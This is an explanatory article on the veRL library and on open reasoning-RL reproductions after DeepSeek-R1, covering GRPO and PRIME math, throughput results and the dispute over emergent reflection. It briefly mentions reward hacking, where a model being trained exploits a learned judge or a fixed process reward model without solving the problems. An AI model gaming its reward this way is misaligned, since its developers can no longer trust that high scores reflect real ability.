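# veRL in open reasoning-RL research after DeepSeek-R1: PRIME, TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zoo, DAPO and Skywork-OR1

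## R1-style training and what veRL contributes to it

veRL (also written verl, for Volcano Engine Reinforcement Learning) is an open-source library for training large language models by reinforcement learning, or RL. In this kind of training a model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Seed team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, started the library as the public version of a research system called HybridFlow. In January 2025 another Chinese company, DeepSeek, reported that RL alone could turn a plain language model into one that reasons at length. DeepSeek published the model but not everything needed to train it, and other groups set out to rebuild the training in the open. PRIME, TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zoo, DAPO and Skywork-OR1 are five open projects of that year that used veRL.

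### What DeepSeek reported, and what it did not release

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek-R1, the one meant for users, went through several stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate written example answers. DeepSeek trained the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without SFT by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model (one pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions). Researchers now call this approach zero RL.

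The reward came from rules. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Responses earned a further reward for keeping their reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek used no learned judge here because it had found that a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit such a judge without solving the problems, which is known as reward hacking.

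DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition whose integer answers are easy to check by program. On the 2024 problems, the model's accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's o1-0912 under the same kind of vote. The strongest models in late 2026 solve long-open research problems in mathematics, so AIME scores from 2025 no longer reflect the state of the art, but they are still useful for comparing training methods.

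The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens (word fragments) to thousands, although no reward depended on length. They began to include reflection, in which the model rechecks its steps, expresses doubt about them or tries another approach. DeepSeek's example, which it called an "aha moment", comes from a partly trained version of R1-Zero. The model is squaring both sides of an equation to remove nested square roots when it stops, writes "Wait, wait", and starts the derivation again.

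DeepSeek presented this as behaviour that nobody had programmed, but a later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives some reason for caution about calling it "emergent". In it, DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's pretraining text included a good deal of written-out reasoning, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so RL may have strengthened habits the base model already had. As counter-evidence, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024 before the first reasoning model, with RL. After about 10,000 updates it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This makes leakage from earlier reasoning models an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out the influence of human-written reflection in the pretraining data.

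The revision also reports results that bear directly on anyone with fewer GPUs than DeepSeek. Early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one brought no meaningful gain on AIME: the responses got longer and began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek's advice was to use large models. When it ran zero RL on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, the result scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, well short of the 72.6% that the same base model reached by imitating R1's outputs. (The revision gives R1-Zero's own final score as 77.9%, not 71.0%.)

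Outsiders had little of this detail in January 2025. DeepSeek had released the weights and outlined its algorithm but kept back the full recipe and the datasets, according to *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025). Within days, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, started a reproduction called Open-R1. Its launch post, *Open-R1*, explained that without DeepSeek's training code, nobody outside knew which settings worked best or how they changed with the model's family and size. DeepSeek still did not publish its training data with the peer-reviewed version of the paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Where that version announces a public address for the data, it prints only "xxx".

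### One training step

R1-Zero's training repeated a short cycle 10,400 times, and most of the later open projects use a variant of it. DeepSeek reported the figures below in the revision.

1. Sample a batch of prompts, here 32 questions.
2. Generate a group of rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is a response that the model writes during training so that it can be scored and learned from. DeepSeek generated 16 per question, 512 in all, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in the run).
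3. Score every rollout with the rule-based reward.
4. Compute each rollout's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected.
5. Update the weights, so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

The fourth step needs some estimate of what to expect. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard algorithm before R1, gets it from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model in training and has to predict the final reward from a half-finished response. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek had introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It drops the value model and uses the average reward of the group as the expectation. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

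$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct, and that a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.5 / 0.87, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5 / 0.87, or about −0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, since the division removes the scale. A correct response has a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer. If only 1 of the 16 were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

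The update then maximises the following objective, here in the token-by-token form found in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on training language models to play Go (*DeepSeek-R1* has the same expression with one ratio for the whole response):

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{L_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}\right]$$

in which each token contributes

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

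Here $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current model assigns to token $t$ of that response, divided by the probability the model assigned to it when generating the response. The two probabilities differ because the model changes between generating a response and training on it. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had been updated 15 times before it trained on the last batch.

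Clipping limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, the objective does not improve further once a token's probability has risen by 20% in a good response or fallen by 20% in a bad one. For the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which allows an elevenfold rise and puts no effective limit on decreases. It warned that lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while higher values could make training unstable.

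The last term is the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model $\pi_{ref}$. DeepSeek estimates the KL divergence as $\pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is zero where the two models agree and grows as their probabilities move apart. For R1-Zero, the weight $\beta$ was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to its starting point.

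$A_i$ is the same for every token of a response. If a response contains a mistaken step but still reaches the correct answer, that step gets the same +1.73 as the step that corrected it.

### Why the step is hard to run

The cycle can be written in a few lines of code, but on a cluster, generation and training have different bottlenecks even though they use the same weights. Generation produces one token at a time and is limited by memory speed, while training processes whole responses at once and is limited by arithmetic. Engineers have built separate software for each: vLLM and SGLang for generation, and Megatron-LM and PyTorch's FSDP for training.

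Training and generation also differ in how the model is best laid out across GPUs. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. It makes sense to split the model into eight pieces for training, one per GPU. Generation is faster with four copies of the model, each split into two pieces, because the copies can produce responses in parallel. The system then has to move the weights from one layout to the other in every cycle. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that means moving 140 GB, which can take over a third of the cycle when the two stages run on different GPUs.

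Among earlier systems, OpenRLHF had to keep two copies of the model on separate GPUs and synchronise them. Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner used the training layout for both training and generation, which made generation slow. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat changed the layout in place, but had to collect the entire model on each GPU.

### The HybridFlow design

Sheng and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, made two main changes. The first was to combine central and distributed control, using each at a different level. In the earlier systems, every GPU ran its own control program. This is fast, but it mixes the code for computing with the code for sending data, so changing the algorithm means editing the program of each model involved. A single central controller is much easier to program, but far too slow if it has to dispatch every small operation to every GPU. In HybridFlow, one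 controller process runs the overall data flow: generating responses, scoring them, computing advantages and updating the weights. Within each of these steps, a group of distributed workers carries out the heavy computation under its own control. The controller handles only references to the data, which travels directly between GPUs.

veRL lets researchers write an algorithm as a short script. PPO took eight lines. Safe-RLHF, which adds a model that scores safety, took five more, and ReMax, which has no value model, mostly required deleting lines. In September 2024, four months before R1, Sheng and colleagues also pointed out that a function that checks mathematical results, or a sandbox that runs code, can replace the learned reward model. This is more or less what an R1-style project needs.

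The other change reduces the traffic in model weights when GPUs switch from training to generation. In an example with four GPUs, each holds a quarter of the model for training and needs half of it for generation. A conventional grouping gives the first half to GPUs 1 and 3 and the second half to GPUs 2 and 4. GPU 2 holds the second quarter, which is not in the half it needs, so it must store that quarter separately and fetch the rest of the model. HybridFlow gives the first half to GPUs 1 and 2 and the second half to GPUs 3 and 4, so each GPU keeps the quarter it has and fetches one more from the other GPU in its pair. By the paper's formulas, the traffic per GPU falls from three quarters of the model to one quarter, with no duplicate storage. Compared with the rival systems, this resharding cut switching time by 55.2% on average, and by up to 89.1% for 70-billion-parameter models.

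Sheng and colleagues measured veRL's throughput at 1.53 to 20.57 times that of the three rivals, using Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on up to 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs. With PPO, veRL averaged 3.67 times the throughput of DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.25 times that of OpenRLHF and 12.52 times that of NeMo-Aligner. The highest ratio was against NeMo-Aligner, whose generation engine lacked a standard cache, and all three rivals were 2024 versions. The tests also fixed every response at 1,024 tokens, whereas reasoning models write responses that are many times longer and vary widely in length, so these ratios are weak evidence about speed in R1-style training. The ease with which researchers can change the algorithm is at least as important an argument for veRL's design.

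Since the workers hide the details of each engine, users can also switch between FSDP and Megatron-LM for training, and between vLLM and SGLang for generation. The developers' post on version 0.7, verl (2026), still describes the same basic division, with a single controller on top and many controllers within each model.

### Who uses it

In the README for version 0.9.1, current in November 2026, verl's maintainers list more than 70 projects built on the library, including all five covered here. They name Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Microsoft Research, Nvidia's research arm, Tsinghua University and UC Berkeley among the organisations that have adopted or contributed to it. Project teams add their own entries, so the list is good evidence of how widely verl is used but little evidence of how heavily each group relies on it.

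ByteDance itself used veRL for a preview of its Doubao-1.5-pro model in January 2025 and for Seed-Thinking-v1.5 that April. By June 2025 the library could train models with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's. In December, Mind Lab used it to run GRPO on a trillion-parameter model with 64 GPUs by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model.

Development has since moved towards agents. In autumn 2025, with version 0.6.0, verl began to run generation as a server, which suits models that call tools over several turns. The code moved from ByteDance's account to a separate verl-project organisation in January 2026. The package page for ByteDance Seed's *verl 0.8.0* (2026) is dated 1 June 2026, and in August the project announced extensions for robot control and image generation. Research papers still build on verl. The maintainers' list of such papers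 includes SPEAR, on training agents, and RuleReasoner, on rule-based reasoning, both from the 2026 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

Other R1 reproductions used other libraries. Hugging Face's *Open R1* runs its GRPO training on TRL, the company's own RL library, according to the repository's instructions. By May 2025 the team had completed the first of its three planned steps, imitating R1's outputs; the second was to reproduce R1-Zero's pure RL. The team also re-ran DeepSeek's tests on the smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on AIME 2024, compared with the 55.5% DeepSeek had reported. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so gaps of a few points between projects may be noise.

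Open-Reasoner-Zero, from a group supported by Tsinghua University and the company StepFun, did attempt the pure RL step. Its developers state on the model's page, *Open Reasoner Zero 7B*, that their framework builds on OpenRLHF. They used plain PPO with a value model, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports that their 32-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's zero-RL run on the same Qwen base model in a tenth of the training steps. R1-Zero's rise in scores and response length can therefore be reproduced without veRL or GRPO.

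## PRIME and TinyZero: two small projects of January 2025

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) came out on 2 January 2025, before DeepSeek published R1. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the University of Illinois and elsewhere wrote it as an extension of veRL, and it joined the library's main branch on 12 March 2025. PRIME is meant to fix a weakness of R1-Zero's method, which gives a mistaken step the same advantage as the rest of the response. PRIME's main run starts from an SFT model, so it is not zero RL.

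### A reward for every token

The obvious remedy is a process reward model (PRM), which scores the steps of a response as well as its end. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) explains why this had rarely worked in RL. Step labels are expensive and hard to define, since a wrong step can still help by ruling out a dead end. Estimating a step's value by generating continuations from it takes about ten times as many rollouts. A PRM that stays fixed while the main model learns is vulnerable to reward hacking.

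PRIME avoids step labels by using a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a response $y$ compares the probability it gives that response with the probability from a reference model, $\pi_{ref}$:

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

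The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Cui and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero.

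Training the reward model requires only right-or-wrong labels for whole responses, and it produces token scores as a by-product. A sigmoid function turns the total reward $r_\phi(y)$ into a predicted probability that the answer is correct, and a standard classification loss (cross-entropy) pushes that prediction towards the label.

One round of PRIME runs as follows.

1. The model in training writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
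2. A program scores them: 1 or 0 for a mathematics answer, and the share of tests passed for code.
3. A filter keeps only the prompts with an accuracy between 20% and 80%. For mathematics, with four responses each, this removes exactly the prompts that the model always or never solves. (DAPO later used a similar filter.)
4. The reward model scores every token, then updates on the same responses and labels.
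5. The token scores and the outcome scores together give the advantages, and the main model updates with PPO's clipping and no KL penalty.

The reward model and the main model both start as copies of the SFT model, which also serves as the reference, so at first every token score is zero and only the outcome reward has an effect.

For the advantage, Cui and colleagues chose a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response with the average of the others. (The method's name is RLOO.) If one of four responses is correct, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong response gets 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. PRIME adds a second term for the token scores:

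$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_o(y^j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses, $r_o$ is the outcome score, $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the average token score of response $j$, and $\gamma$ can discount later rewards. The outcome part is the same for every token of a response, but the sum in front of it runs from token $t$ to the end, so it can differ between tokens.

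### What the token rewards added

Cui and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. They fine-tuned it on 230,000 examples written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in which each reasoning step has one of seven action labels, including VERIFY for checking the work and PIVOT for changing strategy. The model had thus learned to imitate reflection before RL began, so the main run cannot show whether reflection emerges from RL.

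After 592 steps of RL, the SFT model's average score on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks had risen from 28.8% to 43.9%. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, or from one to eight of the 30 problems. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, which gives a steadier estimate, it rose from 4.4% to 24.2%.

Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, averaged 34.6%. Much of its gap with PRIME comes from the two coding benchmarks, where it did poorly. PRIME leads 48.9% to 43.8% on the five mathematics benchmarks, though it is slightly behind on one of them, MATH-500. The claim that PRIME needed a tenth of the data fits the fine-tuning stage, where Alibaba used 2.5 million examples. Alibaba also used 618,000 examples to train a reward model, while PRIME used none. In the RL stage, however, PRIME used more questions than Alibaba (150,000 compared with 66,000), though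 Alibaba sampled far more responses to each.

Most of the improvement over the SFT model did not depend on token rewards. After 240 steps, RLOO with outcome rewards alone reached 36.9% and PRIME reached 41.0%, so the token rewards added about four points. PRIME also reached the same training reward as RLOO alone in 40% as many steps. Each PRIME step took longer, 680 seconds compared with 531, so it took about half the time overall.

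The lead persisted, at 3.7 points when Cui and colleagues trained for 800 steps and 4.4 points when they sampled 16 responses per prompt. Token rewards also raised the scores of other algorithms at 240 steps: PPO from 35.8% to 39.4%, GRPO from 36.1% to 37.8%, and REINFORCE, a simpler method, from 36.0% to 37.8%.

Updating the reward model during training mattered a great deal. The group trained a separate PRM in advance on 500,000 additional responses. Its ability to tell right responses from wrong ones declined as the main model changed if they kept it fixed, but improved if they updated it. Even when updated, it gave worse results than a reward model that started as a copy of the SFT model. The reward model's size made little difference. With a 7-billion-parameter main model, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

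In a side experiment, Cui and colleagues also tried zero RL, which starts from the base model. The 7-billion-parameter run improved much faster than the run from the SFT model and passed Alibaba's instruction-tuned version within 32 steps. A 32-billion-parameter run passed its instruction-tuned counterpart within 16 steps. But progress levelled off after about 50 steps, which the group tentatively attributed to responses becoming less varied.

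### The later case against process rewards

DeepSeek had trained R1 without a PRM, which soon gave researchers a reason to doubt that PRMs were needed. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge the steps of written solutions. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 83.7, on a measure that balances accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. The best model trained specifically as a PRM, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. Using that PRM to pick the best of several answers from R1 or QwQ-32B brought no clear gain over a majority vote.

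Feng and colleagues conclude that RL on final answers also teaches a model to judge steps. R1 is an imperfect example because its training included SFT, but they also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with outcome rewards, and its judging improved along with its problem-solving. Judging was still unreliable on hard problems. On one competition problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its own 64 solutions, of which two were correct. These results don't test PRIME directly, because Feng and colleagues used fixed PRMs to select finished answers, whereas PRIME continually updates its reward model and uses it for training.

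Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise a more relevant objection in *rePIRL*. They prove that the log-ratio can serve as both a process reward and an outcome reward only under strong assumptions, including that the outcome reward equals the total reward of the whole response. They argue that if the outcome reward records only whether the answer is right, PRIME merely spreads that reward over the steps.

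Cui and colleagues partly answer this by describing PRIME as a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. On that view, PRIME is meant to spread the verdict on the final answer across the tokens. But this leaves it with no independent way to penalise a flawed argument that regularly ends in the right answer. PRIME may also reward or penalise the wrong tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total score for a complete response, while the method then relies on scores for unfinished ones. Many different sets of token scores add up to the same total.

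Wu and colleagues also compared PRIME in veRL with plain RLOO, using 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems from PRIME's dataset. The figures are average accuracies.

| Starting model | Subject | RLOO, outcome reward only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 31.7% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Coding | 24.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 38.4% | 39.3% |
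| Qwen3-4B-Base | Coding | 35.5% | 31.1% |

PRIME was about a point ahead in two cases and behind by more in the other two. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics took 14.6 hours with PRIME and 9 with RLOO. These runs suggest that the four-point gain depends on the setting. They do not refute the original result, because Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and their models and datasets were smaller than PRIME's.

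*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) later adapted the idea to agents by scoring whole actions instead of tokens and learning from pairs of better and worse attempts.

### TinyZero and the Countdown game

TinyZero appeared on 24 January 2025, within days of R1. Two of its six authors, Lifan Yuan and Hao Peng, had also worked on PRIME. It is a true zero-RL project, but much smaller than DeepSeek's. *TinyZero* applied RL to Qwen2.5 base models on two narrow tasks, multiplication and Countdown, with code built on veRL. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the cost of seeing an "aha moment" at under $30.

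In Countdown, the player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game suits a cheap experiment because it requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error. A program can check a proposed expression by evaluating it, so a rule-based reward is enough.

In the X thread announcing the project, Pan reported results for models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest model guessed an answer and stopped, while the larger ones learned to search, check their answers and revise them. An instruction-tuned model learned faster than a base model and wrote more readable responses, but reached about the same final score. PPO, GRPO and PRIME all worked, though the group had not tuned the algorithms' settings and declined to rank them. The models' behaviour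 also depended on the task. In multiplication, they learned to break the product into parts.

The evidence for all this is a thread, public training logs and code that others can run. In an early version of the project's README, the developers promised a paper. A later version, reproduced on RepoMind's *Jiayi-Pan / TinyZero*, replaces that line with a notice about a different paper by the group and still lists the repository as the suggested citation. No TinyZero paper seems to have followed. The repository is no longer maintained, and its README now directs users to the latest version of veRL, according to Starlog's *TinyZero*.

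### Did the model learn to check itself "all on its own"?

According to TinyZero's README, the 3-billion-parameter base model "develops self-verification and search abilities all on its own" through RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), researchers at Stanford and the company SynthLabs, used TinyZero's code to examine this claim. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B the same training on Countdown, with 250 steps of PPO and four responses per prompt. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses grew longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

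To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the responses: checking results (verification), abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often even than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times its size. RL can only reinforce behavior that appears in successful responses, so if a model hardly ever backtracks, RL has little backtracking to reinforce.

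This comparison alone cannot establish the cause, since Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama briefly before RL on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen reasoning habits. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. It stayed at about 30–35% with two control versions, one with an empty chain of reasoning and one padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, so extra length alone did not explain the improvement.

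Llama did just as well after training on examples with only wrong answers as it did after training on examples with correct ones, so the pattern of reasoning helped, not the solutions. When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification, and the other two faded.

Since these examples all came from Countdown, the group also tried more general text. They had Qwen2.5-32B sort web pages about mathematics by whether they showed the four habits, and rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. They then pretrained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of either habit-rich or habit-poor text. After RL, the version trained on habit-rich text performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little. Qwen had rewritten both sets, so exposure to its style does not explain the difference.

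The experiments cover only one game and two small models, and 250 steps of training cannot rule out that an unaided Llama would reach the same result with much longer training. The experiments are still strong evidence against the broad reading of TinyZero's claim. Nobody showed TinyZero's models how to check their work during RL, but the Qwen base model that Gandhi and colleagues tested already did so some of the time, and RL made it do so more often.

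## SimpleRL-Zoo: ten base models and the dispute over emergent reflection

Gandhi and colleagues compared two base models on one number game. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, March 2025) made a similar comparison of ten base models on ordinary mathematics problems. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, noted that most open zero-RL projects had started from Qwen2.5, whose base models already follow instructions and check some of their work. They wanted to know whether the results would hold for models that do neither.

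In a blog post of 25 January 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) described the group's first experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,000 problems, and reported an "aha moment" after a few steps. According to the project's README, *simpleRL reason* (2025), that version ran on OpenRLHF, while the ten-model study uses GRPO on veRL. The group therefore switched libraries between January and March, for reasons not stated in the README.

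### One recipe for ten models

The training problems came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. Zeng and colleagues made an easy, a medium and a hard set of about 8,000 problems each, and trained each model on the set that suited its ability. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Each training step used 1,024 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, and the other settings were nearly the same for all ten models. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

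All ten models improved. The table shows six of them, with each model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks and its AIME 2024 score averaged over 32 attempts.

| Base model | Six-benchmark average, before → after | AIME 2024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
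| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

More than half of Llama's gain came from GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, and its AIME score did not change. Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models, but greater length did not reliably indicate better reasoning. Many of Mistral-7B's responses were incoherent mixtures of languages that continued until they reached the length limit.

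### What made training fail

Penalizing incorrect formatting harmed training. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response without a boxed answer, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses, failed to improve and finally collapsed. Weak base models often solve a problem without boxing the answer, so the penalty discouraged correct solutions. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but its accuracy also suffered later in training.

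The difficulty of the training problems also had to suit the model. Mistral-7B collapsed when trained on the hard set because it rarely found a correct answer and so had little to learn from. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, had lower accuracy and shorter responses when trained on easier sets. After 100 steps, Mistral-Small-24B scored about six points higher with 32 rollouts per prompt than with eight, while one or four made training unstable.

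SFT before RL lowered the model's final score. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, for different numbers of steps and then ran the same RL. After RL, the model averaged 49.6% without SFT, 44.6% with 20 SFT steps, 38.9% with 200 and 34.0% with 4,000. Fine-tuning on short worked math solutions gave a better starting score but a lower final one, and the model checked its work less often.

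SFT is not always harmful. Gandhi and colleagues had improved Llama by fine-tuning it on examples of backtracking. In the January blog post, a model that first imitated long, reflective solutions averaged 50.9% after RL, compared with 48.8% without that stage. The behavior a model learns from the examples seems to matter more than whether there is an SFT stage.

### Counting reflection

Zeng and colleagues measured reflection as the share of responses that contained each of four behaviours: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumeration (working through all the cases). They took the first three from Gandhi and colleagues. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in responses to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

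Other groups had measured reflection by counting words such as "wait", "recheck" and "however". In DeepSeek-Math-7B, these words stayed rare throughout training while GPT-4o identified more and more reflection. The researchers read the responses and found checks that used none of these words. In one, the model recalculated a dot product and two lengths before using them to find an angle.

In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. Enumeration and verification became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed strong reasoning behaviours from the start, and these behaviours hardly changed, although the models' scores rose by about 15 points.

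These labels may overstate how often useful behaviours occurred, because GPT-4o was instructed to "actively identify and emphasize" them. Part of the rise in reflection may also come from models attempting more problems, since a model that does not attempt a problem has no solution to check. In one printed example, an untrained model rambles about multiples of 3 and 4 and then emits a chat-formatting marker.

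### Opposite reports about Qwen2.5-32B

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-32B in *DAPO*, and report that checking and reflection were virtually absent early in training. They conclude that RL produced "entirely new modes of reasoning". Zeng and colleagues, however, found plenty of reflection in the same base model before any RL.

The evidence in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which tracks labelled responses throughout training, is stronger than that in *DAPO*, which gives two sample responses from the trained model and no counts. The prompts may also have differed. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used Qwen's own chat format and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while *DAPO* does not print its training prompt. The prompt can greatly affect how a base model performs. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the average score of untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 0.0%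 to 38.2% by changing only the text around the question.

Liu and colleagues also looked for reflection in base models before RL training, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero. They asked each model 500 MATH questions, eight times each. They counted a response as reflective if it contained a phrase from a short list and GPT-4o-mini also classified it as reflective. Nearly all the base models produced some reflective responses. DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Aha!" in one response and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in another.

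Their measure is generous in one respect, since it counts a question if any of its eight responses contains reflection. If only 5% of responses contained reflection, about a third of the questions would still count. Reflection can therefore be present in a base model even if someone reading a few early responses sees almost none.

In one of the two *DAPO* examples, an AIME problem about the residents of "Aimeville", the trained model gets 54.75 people and starts again because the number must be whole. Qwen2.5-7B without RL training does much the same in an example from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It gets a negative number of people, writes that there is an error, and tries twice more. This example shows that a smaller model of the same family could reflect without RL, but Yue and colleagues picked their examples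 from 2,048 samples, so it doesn't show how often that happens. The *DAPO* observation is therefore better evidence that RL made reflection common than that RL created it.

Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question from R1-Zero and compared those with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

### Does RL add ability?

If RL mainly makes existing habits more frequent, the same might be true of correct answers. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

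$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If RL only made such rare successes more frequent, it would raise pass@1, but the base model would match the RL-trained model's pass@$k$ at large $k$.

Zeng and colleagues compared Mistral-Small-24B before and after RL on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions. The trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model for every $k$ up to 128. They took this as strong evidence that RL had improved the model's reasoning and was not just reordering its answers.

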